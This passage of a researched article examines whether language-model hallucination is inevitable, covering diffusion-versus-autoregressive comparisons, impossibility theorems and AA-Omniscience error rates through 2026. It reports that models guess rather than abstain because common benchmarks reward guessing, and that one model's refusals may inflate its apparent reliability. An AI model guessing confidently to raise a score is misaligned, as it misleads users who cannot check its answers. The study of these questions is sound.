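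Guo and Tan (2026), in *Lost in Diffusion*, ran the most direct comparison so far. They paired each of two diffusion models with an autoregressive model of the same size, and tested all four before any post-training. LLaDA-8B has a similar design to Meta's Llama 3 8B, but its developers trained it separately. Dream-7B started from the trained weights of Qwen2.5-7B, so the two shared most of their knowledge. The tests, adapted from those of Bang and colleagues, covered 5,000 short questions, 250 requests for long answers and 2,000 invented names of species and medicines.

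| | Llama 3 8B (autoregressive) | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | Qwen2.5-7B (autoregressive) | Dream-7B (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 85.9% | 95.1% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| Accuracy | 10.3% | 3.9% | 9.1% | 6.0% |
| Supported claims in long answers | 40.8% | 27.1% | 37.6% | 34.5% |
| Invented names treated as real | 73.4% | 87.1% | 94.1% | 98.5% |

The diffusion models did worse on every line. One reason may be that they couldn't revise a word once they had filled it in, so early mistakes stayed in the text and influenced the rest. More rounds of filling in improved Dream's long answers but made no difference to LLaDA's, perhaps because LLaDA mostly worked from left to right.

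Guo and Tan acknowledge that the match is imperfect. Turning Qwen into a diffusion model required further training, which may have damaged some of its knowledge, and neither diffusion model had been trained on blocks as long as those in the test. Results after post-training were mixed. LLaDA2.0-mini, a diffusion model built from the autoregressive Ling-mini-2.0, treated 39% of the invented names as real, compared with 80% for Ling. It also did slightly better on the short questions. But it often refused in the same stock phrases, so Guo and Tan can't tell whether it was better at detecting gaps in its knowledge or simply refused more often.

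Image-captioning models provide a cleaner comparison. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) had models caption 500 photographs and counted the objects they named that weren't there. These made up 19.6% of the objects named by Dimple, a diffusion model, and 14.5% of those named by LLaVA-Next, an autoregressive model trained on the same data. Making Dimple write from left to right, without changing its weights, lowered its rate to 16.2%. The same change slightly improved a second diffusion model. But another diffusion model, Dream-VL, had the lowest rate, 11.7%, so the order of writing can't be the main influence. Naming an object that isn't in a photograph is also a different kind of error from recalling a false fact from memory.

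*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains that some newer diffusion models can correct themselves by blanking out words they have already written and filling them in again using more of the surrounding text. On a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the output resembles human text, one such model rose from 0.40 to 0.66 as its developers increased the number of rounds from 1,024 to 4,096. A plain diffusion model scored 0.04 and an autoregressive one 0.76. The score doesn't measure truth, and Guo and Tan left testing such methods for hallucination to later work.

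A fair test would train both kinds of model from scratch on the same data, at a size that people use, and then count their false statements. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trains both kinds from scratch with identical data and computing power. But its models have at most 163 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), compared with seven or eight billion in Guo and Tan's. It also assesses text quality only by inspection and doesn't measure hallucination.

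Even a fair comparison with diffusion models would not test LeCun's own proposal, a design that would score whole answers. Diffusion models still learn to predict missing words from the surrounding text.

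## Do the theorems show that hallucination is unavoidable?

Since late 2023, researchers have published several proofs that language models must hallucinate. Unlike LeCun's algebraic argument, three of the best known don't depend on errors adding up over a long text. How much the proofs show depends on what counts as a hallucination and which systems they cover.

### A truth built to contradict the model

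Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, imagine a simplified world in which every possible question has exactly one correct answer. They treat a language model as a computable function, meaning a fixed procedure that a computer could carry out and that always finishes. Its developers may train it on any finite number of correct examples. The model counts as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one of the infinitely many possible questions wrongly.

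The proof uses diagonalization, which Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose we number all the questions and all the models, counting each stage of training as a separate model. We then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. In this small example, each correct answer is the entry on the diagonal plus one.

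| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 2 | **3** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2 and model 3 on question 3. If the table goes on forever, every model on the list is wrong somewhere. The correct answers are computable too, because a program could run each model on its own question and add one to the result. In a stronger version, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of every model up to that row. Model 3 is then wrong on question 3 and every later question, so each model makes infinitely many errors.

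Xu and colleagues say that all existing language models fit on one such list because their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. No program can list every computable function that always returns an answer, so for the general case they apply the argument to one system at a time. The theorem then covers every computable system, whatever its architecture or training, but the set of correct answers used to show that one system hallucinates may not show that another does.

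The proof is sound, but it defines the correct answers so that they differ from the model's. It guarantees that the model fails in some possible world, which need not be ours. A person would fail the same test if a computer could in principle reproduce their answers. So the theorem can't show that language models are less reliable than people, or than the design LeCun proposes.

Xu and colleagues name some real tasks that language models cannot always do. One is to list every string of n letters in a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ of these strings, over a million when n is 20, so existing models must fail at some length. Another is to decide whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another, which no program can do correctly in every case.

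But a model can decline such tasks. The formal definition counts any output other than the correct one as a hallucination, even "I don't know", but in their discussion Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They say only that a model will be wrong in some formal world if it answers some unfamiliar questions. They also exempt models that use outside knowledge, such as search results, because the theorem assumes that a model learns the truth only from training examples.

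In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, said that the proof appeared to be correct but was too broad to explain why a model makes up a particular thing. He pointed out that models hallucinate on simple requests, not just on problems that computers can't solve. Even so, he said that nobody can guarantee that generated text is factual, and he recommended pairing models with separate verifiers.

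Infinitely many errors can also be extremely rare in practice. Suppose a model answers the first billion questions on the list correctly and all the rest wrongly. If only one in a million of the questions people ask comes from the rest, the model's error rate is one in a million. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make this objection in the title of their paper, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept the diagonal argument but deny that it explains the errors users encounter.

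### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derive a rate of hallucination. They study arbitrary facts, which no rule can derive from other facts. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at Salumeria. They define a hallucination as a plausible but false statement of this kind.

The setting is ideal in that the training documents contain no falsehoods and at most one such fact each, and the model writes without a prompt that could mislead it. Kalai and Vempala also assume that false statements far outnumber true ones, and that the training data gives no reason to think one unseen statement more likely than another.

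A model is calibrated, in the special sense used here, if it writes statements about as often as they occur in the kind of text it learned from. More exactly, the statements it generates with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in real text.

The rate comes from a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. It uses the observations so far to estimate the chance that the next one will be something new. If one observation is removed from the sample, its fact is missing from the rest only if it appeared exactly once. The share of observations whose fact appeared exactly once is therefore a good estimate of that chance.

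A calibrated model must give unseen statements about as much probability as real text does. But the model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. With at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents and the hallucination rate is the share of everything generated.

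Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthdays are stated only once. By Turing's method, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays aren't in the data. A calibrated model would also make about 20% of its birthday statements about such people, and would get the date right only one time in 365, so about a fifth of its birthday statements would be false.

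The 2023 formula can't confirm this figure, because there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one. Its third term comes to 82 percentage points, more than cancelling the 20%. The formula works for lunches or citations, where the possible falsehoods are vastly more numerous. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues prove a tighter version for questions with one arbitrary answer, which also allows for prompts and abstention. For birthdays it is

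error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of the N training examples that are the only one to answer their question, and δ measures miscalibration. With s = 20%, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18.0%. They also describe a perfectly calibrated method that errs on at most 20.1%, so the true minimum lies between those figures.

The 20% is an illustration, and the actual share varies with the kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala suggest that half of all posts about people's lunches might appear only once. References to books and articles usually appear many times, on authors' pages and in indexes, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Yet lawyers had already been fined for citing invented legal cases. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may cause false references, because a model has to store a great deal besides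 titles. The theorem doesn't apply to arithmetic either, because arithmetic follows rules.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that this framework has no independent notion of truth. A fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia lacks counts as a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala had already noted that they could define the facts separately without changing the result, though this would take more notation.

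Kalai and Vempala's result concerns pretrained models, and they write that, despite their paper's title, it does not mean hallucination is inevitable. Post-training can reduce hallucination by making a model less calibrated, though Vempala told Scientific American that such a model might write more formulaically.

### Recognizing a valid answer

Kalai and colleagues later generalized this result to one that ties producing falsehoods to the difficulty of recognizing them. They divide all plausible texts into valid ones (V), including honest abstentions, and errors (E). A hallucination is a text in E, so a biography with one false detail counts as an error.

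They then set up a test that is half valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half random errors. The task is to label each text as valid or not. Any language model can take this test if a text counts as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. For any model trained on error-free data,

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

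Here δ, a weak measure of miscalibration, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cutoff and their total probability in the training data.

The proof considers the two ways to misclassify a text. One is to put an error above the cutoff, which means the model gives it a probability greater than 1/|E|. So if 10% of all possible errors are above the cutoff, the model generates them at least 10% of the time. The other is to put a valid text below the cutoff. If 10% of the training text falls there, the model must put about 10% of its probability there too, give or take δ. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Errors make up the rest. Adding the two parts gives the bound, and the factor of 2 appears because each kind of text makes up half the test.

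When the other two terms are small, a model that misclassifies 10% of the texts must generate errors at least nearly 20% of the time. For facts it can't distinguish from falsehoods at all, the misclassification rate approaches 50% and the minimum error rate approaches 100%.

Rare facts are only one cause of misclassification. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. The reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and gave the correct answer, 1. A better model can therefore remove this kind of error, though no model can work out an unpublished birthday.

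Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave the texts above the cutoff too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and pretraining tends to make such improvements. Post-training optimizes for other things and may not keep δ small. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that the pretrained model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning.

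Abbott, in *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, objects that the company's account confuses producing fluent language with producing valid statements. That is a reasonable complaint about the informal summary, which moves quickly from predicting words to judging truth. It applies less to the theorem, which considers only plausible texts, so fluency is not at issue. The theorem also uses the model's probabilities as a score, without assuming that the model judges truth, and shows what follows if those probabilities separate true statements from false ones poorly.

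### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, and abstaining has none, so abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. The same is true for a model with search when the search finds nothing.

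"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular tests, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading guide may rank declining to answer below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At t = 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly says 2, which the 2026 version corrects.) If a model has a 60% chance of being right, answering gains 0.2 points on average at the 50% threshold and loses 0.6 at the 75% threshold.

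Indian entrance exams have penalized wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues build on this practice by proposing that the question itself state the penalty and that developers apply the rule to the tests that already dominate leaderboards. They argue that another specialized hallucination test would have little effect while hundreds of other tests reward guessing.

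In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They had each model answer every question twice, compare the answers, and abstain if they disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method scored higher than the model alone at every penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

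The experiment shows that the choice of score can determine whether a useful method looks like an improvement. It doesn't show how much of the hallucination in today's products comes from developers pursuing higher test scores. In OpenAI's summary, Kalai and colleagues say that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. Whether training models to abstain has worked is a separate, empirical question.

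### What OpenAI was said to have admitted

Much of the press read the 2025 paper as an admission by OpenAI that hallucination is unavoidable. Computerworld reported that OpenAI had acknowledged "fundamental mathematical constraints that cannot be solved through better engineering". Mind Matters' *AI Will Keep Hallucinating, says OpenAI* (2025) quoted the passage and took the same view. heise online's *OpenAI Paper* reported that even OpenAI thought hallucinations couldn't be completely eliminated, but added that there was a way out. The Illinois Institute of Technology's library guide *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* says "we now know" that hallucinations are inevitable.

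The paper has a passage headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", which are models that have had only pretraining. In its summary, OpenAI lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable among common misconceptions and responds, "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." OpenAI also says there that accuracy will never reach 100%, but the press reading makes sense only if a model must give a wrong answer whenever it can't find the right one. heise online supported its report with a sentence about pretraining, but according to the rest of that passage, later stages should ideally remove these errors.

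But OpenAI's denial is weaker than it sounds. To show that a model without hallucinations can exist, Kalai and colleagues describe a question-and-answer database joined to a calculator. It answers questions when it can look up or compute the answer, and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates if the database is correct, but it can't do most of what people use a chatbot for.

A general model has to judge its own uncertainty. Suppose its confidence matches its accuracy perfectly, it answers only when it is more than 90% sure, and its average confidence in those answers is 95%. One in 20 of those answers is still wrong. A higher threshold would lower that share but make the model abstain more often. To bring the share to zero, the model would have to answer only when it is certain.

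### From the theorems to the forecasts

These proofs do little to support LeCun's argument. Kalai and Vempala note that learning to predict the next token is statistically the same task as learning to predict whole documents. Kalai and colleagues add that human speakers also produce one word at a time. Their theorem applies to any model fitted to the distribution of text, though they acknowledge that a particular architecture can introduce further errors. A well-calibrated diffusion model trained on the same text would have the same minimum error rate on facts that appear once.

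The statistical theorems also don't show that the products in the forecasts must hallucinate. Developers had trained those products further, and the lower bound disappears once post-training makes δ large enough. In the birthday example, a δ of 20 percentage points is enough. The theorems therefore allow for post-training to succeed, but they don't show that it will, since a badly calibrated model can still be wrong about every birthday.

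Abstaining also leaves questions unanswered, a drawback that the optimistic forecasts rarely mentioned. In the birthday example, the model would have to decline about one question in five to avoid giving false dates. Search could supply some of the missing dates, but only those that someone has published.

The theorem of Xu and colleagues supports the weakest claim of impossibility, that no general system will answer every possible question correctly. None of these results shows that errors must remain common on the questions people ask, so Bender's and Marcus's informal claims need other support. The proofs are also no excuse for a missed deadline, because they did not rule out Suleyman's prediction that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated".

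### Later proofs and their conditions

In newer work, researchers mostly study when hallucination can be avoided and what must be given up to avoid it. Some study "generation in the limit", in which an algorithm sees more and more examples from an unknown language and must produce new strings that belong to it. A string outside the language is a hallucination. According to Kalai and colleagues, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) found that, for many collections of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

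*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) is about how low an algorithm's error rate can go if it is allowed to keep making errors. For some collections of languages, the rate can fall to zero even though the errors never stop. For at least one collection, no algorithm can keep the rate below any fixed level short of 100%. Between these extremes there is a strict hierarchy, in which allowing a higher rate lets algorithms handle more collections. The languages are abstract, and the theorems don't place English or any body of facts within the hierarchy.

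*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) adds abstention to the computability argument. Two sets of questions are computably inseparable if no program that always answers yes or no can answer yes to everything in one set and no to everything in the other. A program that may say "I don't know" can avoid every error, but only by abstaining on some questions that have an answer.

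*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) attributes hallucination to limited memory. It treats the problem as membership testing, which means deciding whether a statement belongs to a stored set of facts. Amr Awadallah, chief executive of the AI company Vectara, made the argument informally when he told Scientific American that models train on far more data than they can store. By a standard result, a memory that recognizes every stored fact but wrongly accepts a share ε of false ones needs at least about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. That is 6.6 bits to accept 1% of falsehoods and 10 bits to accept 0.1%. Greater reliability therefore requires moderately more memory, but limited memory doesn't fix an error rate that developers can never improve.

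*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) assumes that the world is open, so no finite experience covers everything a model may encounter. Arbuzov and colleagues expect repairs to succeed in limited uses, but they conclude that no finite set of fixes can cover an open-ended domain that keeps producing new kinds of failure. They estimate that finding five more kinds would take about 15 times as many observed failures, and ten more about 220 times as many, if discovery slows as they postulate.

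## How did error rates change when models answered from memory?

The theorems allow for both high and very low error rates, so only measurements can show how the forecasts fared. Without documents or search, the most accurate models answered about a third of hard factual questions correctly at the end of 2024 and two thirds in September 2026. The number of wrong answers did not clearly fall until 2026. At the end of 2025, some leading models still gave as many as their predecessors had in mid-2024, because new models often guessed more than the ones they replaced.

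### OpenAI's figures up to August 2025

OpenAI publishes a system card, a document about the model's tests and risks, with each major model. The card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025), issued on 16 April 2025, reports results on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly available facts about people. For each test, it gives an accuracy and a "hallucination rate". The latter again seems to mean the error rate, because the two figures for the older model o1 add up to only 63% on PersonQA, and abstentions would make up the rest.

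The table adds two models from sources already discussed: GPT-4o, which Wei and colleagues tested in 2024, and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Each figure is a percentage of all questions.

| | SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Abstained | PersonQA: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38 | 61 | 1 | – | – | – |
| o1 | 47 | 44 | 9 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
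| o3 | 49 | 51 | 0 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 1 | 36 | 48 | 16 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | – | – | – |

The error rate on PersonQA doubled from o1 to o3. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones, so its score of right answers minus wrong ones fell from 31 to 26. OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" and wrote that it needed more research to understand why. It called the same effect minor on SimpleQA, but o3 gave only two more right answers per 100 questions than o1 on that test and seven more wrong ones.

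The smaller o4-mini did much worse on both tests, which OpenAI had expected because small models know less. OpenAI later reported SimpleQA figures for o4-mini that were four points better on each measure than those in the system card. Gaps of a few points between models in such tables may therefore mean little.

The card doesn't mention browsing in these tests. The finished o3 product could search the web, but a model that looked up SimpleQA's answers would be unlikely to get half of them wrong, so the model almost certainly answered from memory.

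### One test for the whole period

OpenAI's figures cover only one company's models, and outsiders can't run PersonQA. Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 and has also run it on models from 2024, so that benchmark is better suited to a comparison over time.

Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. They wanted questions only an expert could answer, and tested them on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partially correct. Another asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case.

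The models answer without tools or documents and, unlike in SimpleQA, which only poses the questions, they are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and only three of the 36 models were above zero at launch: Claude 4.1 Opus (4.8), GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Artificial Analysis said in its announcement that all the others were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

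The leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues on 4 March 2026 gives accuracy and hallucination rate for more than 200 models and settings. The number of wrong answers per 100 questions follows from the two:

wrong = (100 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

For o1, which had an accuracy of 34.7% and a hallucination rate of 69.3%, the formula gives 65.3 × 0.693, or about 45 wrong answers per 100 questions. The table applies the formula to a selection of models and adds three from later in 2026. "Neither" covers abstentions and partially correct answers. Dates are release dates or, from April 2026, the dates of the first published score used here.

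| Model | Date | Right | Wrong | Neither | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August version | August 2024 | 24 | 45 | 31 | −22 | 59% |
| GPT-4o, November version | November 2024 | 20 | 30 | 50 | −11 | 38% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35 | 45 | 20 | −11 | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | February 2025 | 28 | 28 | 44 | 0 | 39% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 38 | 54 | 8 | −15 | 87% |
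| Claude 4 Sonnet, reasoning | May 2025 | 22 | 22 | 56 | 0 | 29% |
| GPT-5, high effort | August 2025 | 41 | 49 | 11 | −8 | 82% |
| GPT-5.1, high effort | November 2025 | 38 | 32 | 30 | 6 | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high effort | November 2025 | 56 | 40 | 4 | 16 | 91% |
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | December 2025 | 44 | 45 | 11 | −1 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 55 | 22 | 22 | 33 | 50% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 | 86% |
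| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 43 | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 43 | 73% |

Each figure is rounded separately, so some rows don't add up exactly. The same leaderboard shows Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.1 Opus with a hallucination rate of 0% and lists no accuracy for either. The zeros must be missing data, since Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of 48% at launch.

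Older models are at a slight disadvantage here because Jackson and colleagues favored recent facts. Fewer than 2% of the questions concern something first published in 2025, but a model trained on text from 2023 would also miss anything first published in 2024.

### At the end of 2024

Crovitz expected models to "begin to stop" making things up by the end of 2024. That was also the deadline for Suleyman's forecast, if read strictly, and the early end of Altman's range.

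Every model from 2024 on the March 2026 leaderboard gave more wrong answers than right ones. The newest of these from OpenAI, o1, answered considerably more questions correctly than the August version of GPT-4o but made just as many errors, because it abstained less. The November version of GPT-4o abstained more than the August version, giving 15 fewer wrong answers and four fewer right ones per 100 questions.

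Progress looks better on SimpleQA, where o1 was more accurate than GPT-4o and made 28% fewer errors, though that is well short of a halving. This figure understates the progress since Altman and Suleyman made their forecasts in June 2023, because GPT-4o was a year newer than the models they had in mind. Neither SimpleQA's published results nor the AA-Omniscience leaderboard includes the original GPT-4, so the two tests can't show the whole change since then.

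### Spring and mid-2025

OpenAI released o3 exactly a year after Habib told a London audience that the problem could be solved "within a year". On AA-Omniscience, o3 gave 54 wrong answers per 100 questions and o1 gave 45, so the rise in OpenAI's system card also appears on questions that OpenAI didn't choose. These results don't settle Habib's forecast, which was about calibration, but o3 seldom abstained, even when invited to in the prompt.

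Claude models answered much more cautiously at the time. In reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got as many questions right as wrong and left 44 in 100 without a full answer. Claude 4 Sonnet, released three months later, made fewer errors but gave fewer correct answers. At the end of June 2025, when the longer period in Altman's forecast ended, the best net scores on the list for models released by then were about zero. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had one of the highest shares of correct answers that summer, got 39 questions in 100 right and 53 wrong.

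GPT-5 arrived in August, a few weeks after that deadline. OpenAI's best example of its improvement was a comparison of small models on SimpleQA, in which gpt-5-thinking-mini gave about two thirds fewer wrong answers than o4-mini. The improvement was smaller on AA-Omniscience. Wrong answers per 100 questions fell by about a third from o4-mini (60) to GPT-5 mini at high effort (41), and by about a tenth from o3 (54) to the full-size GPT-5 (49).

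### At the end of 2025

The largest gain in knowledge so far came in the last weeks of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released two days after Artificial Analysis announced the test, got 56 of every 100 questions right, 15 more than GPT-5. It also answered almost every question, and got 40 of the other 44 wrong.

GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 guessed less and gave 32 wrong answers each. In December, GPT-5.2 gave 45, the same number as GPT-4o in August 2024. Over those sixteen months, the accuracy of OpenAI's flagship model nearly doubled with no lasting reduction in errors, because the additional correct answers replaced abstentions rather than wrong answers.

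This was also Suleyman's deadline, on the more generous reading. About 42% of the answers that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave were wrong. That is about twice the 20% that Marcus attributed to Suleyman, but the questions were selected for their difficulty, so these results alone can't show that a forecast about ordinary use was wrong.

Error rates also depend on the effort setting. At medium effort, GPT-5.2 got 38 of every 100 questions right and 38 wrong. At the highest effort, it got six more right and seven more wrong. The highest setting looks better if only accuracy is reported, but a user who wanted few false answers would choose medium effort.

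### The records of 2026

In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro became the first model on the leaderboard to halve the August GPT-4o's error rate without losing accuracy. It gave 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and answered more than twice as many correctly as GPT-4o had. Its net score of 33 was still the highest on 24 April, when Jackson and colleagues listed Claude Opus 4.7 at 26 and GPT-5.5 at 20.

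In June, Claude Fable 5 took the record, which Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed to its accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate. By 18 August it had a score of 43 on the leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 37. On 5 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led that leaderboard with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra was not among the three most accurate entries, the third of which was 65% accurate, so it gave at most about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions.

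A one-point lead is not meaningful, because even on a test of 6,000 questions, chance in which questions are included shifts a net score by about a point either way. Artificial Analysis also replaced the model that grades the answers. In its August 2026 update, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that this changed its overall index, which includes AA-Omniscience, by less than a point for most models. Fable 5's score also reflects more than one model, because Anthropic's product passes some requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and did so on 9% of the questions in this test.

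None of this could explain a rise in the record from 5 to 44 in under ten months. But the record is a net score, and it rose in two different ways.

### Knowledge without restraint

The clearest comparison is between two models on the April 2026 leaderboard. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but its net score of 20 means that it also gave 37 wrong answers per 100 questions. It therefore gave a wrong answer to 86% of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only two fewer right answers per 100 questions, and 15 fewer wrong ones. Someone who chose GPT-5.5 for its accuracy would have received about two false answers for every three true ones, even after telling the model that it was better to admit ignorance.

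A model can also decline to answer more often without becoming more accurate. After three months of further development, Gemini 3.1 Pro was no more accurate than Gemini 3 Pro, but it gave 22 wrong answers, down from 40.

Anthropic's models that summer changed in the opposite direction. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, which raised its accuracy from Fable 5's 65.4% to 67.2% and its hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. It gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones per 100 questions than Fable 5, so the net score didn't change.

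The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* describes a similar trade-off. Opus 5 scored seven points higher than its predecessor, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50%. The August leaderboard's accuracy of 61% and net score of 37 imply a higher rate, about 62%. The evaluator's own figures are safer to use, but at either rate Opus 5 guessed at least half the time when it didn't have the right answer.

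The number of wrong answers depends on how much a model knows and how readily it guesses when it doesn't know. Between the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and Fable 5.1, the share of questions that the model failed to get right fell from 76% to 33%, but the hallucination rate, which is the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, rose from 59% to 73%. Wrong answers per 100 questions fell from 45 to 24, entirely because the newer model knew more. If Fable 5.1 had guessed only as readily as GPT-4o, it would have given about 20.

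A model can have a very low hallucination rate without being very accurate. In August 2026, the lowest rate on the leaderboard was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that ranked far from the top for accuracy. Models that often declined to answer were rare until late 2025. Of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested, only one attempted fewer than 65% of the questions.

### The harder version of October 2026

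For version 1.1, the shorter and harder test of October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions. It also removed the 600 questions it had published, because developers could have trained on them. Scores on the two versions don't form one series, but they can be roughly linked through Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 43 on the old version and 46 on the new one. Most models scored lower on the new version.

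On 1 November, Artificial Analysis listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Carbon was eight points ahead of Fable 5.1, which had been within a point of the old record, and both models answered the same questions.

Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%. If it got a questions in 100 right and w wrong, then

a − w = 54 and w = 0.11 × (100 − a),

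which gives about 59 right and 5 wrong, with 37 left over. Fable 5.1 was more knowledgeable, with 68 right, but it gave 22 wrong answers. About 7% of the answers that Carbon gave were false, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. If a wrong answer lost nine points instead of one, Carbon would still score above zero and Fable 5.1 would drop to about −130.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate on the list, 4%. Its net score was no higher than Fable 5.1's 46, so it must have answered at most about 48 of every 100 questions correctly and between two and four incorrectly. Someone who wants answers to as many questions as possible would still prefer Fable 5.1, but someone who can't check the answers would do better with Carbon or Argon.

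These are the first results in the series that combine broad knowledge with few false statements. They came almost two years after Suleyman's strict deadline and ten months after the generous one. Not every recent model achieved this. Fable 5.1, released weeks before the new test, still guessed on more than two thirds of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

Leaked questions probably don't explain the scores. Artificial Analysis published a sample of the new version's questions too, and across 86 models the average net score on the public questions was within 0.2 points of the average on the private ones.

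### From hard questions to everyday ones

Jackson and colleagues warn that their groupings of models by reliability may not hold for questions of a different difficulty. The results are also weak evidence about ordinary use, since few people ask a chatbot about things like the heating value of coal coke.

As an invented example, suppose that one in 50 of the questions people ask is as hard as those in the AA-Omniscience test, and that a model answers 45% of these wrongly but only 0.5% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 1.4%. If a better model halves only the errors on the hard questions, the overall rate falls to 0.9%. So a model could do badly on the test and still come close to one wrong answer in a hundred, a rate that would be tolerable for everyday questions. It could also halve its errors on the test without most users noticing.

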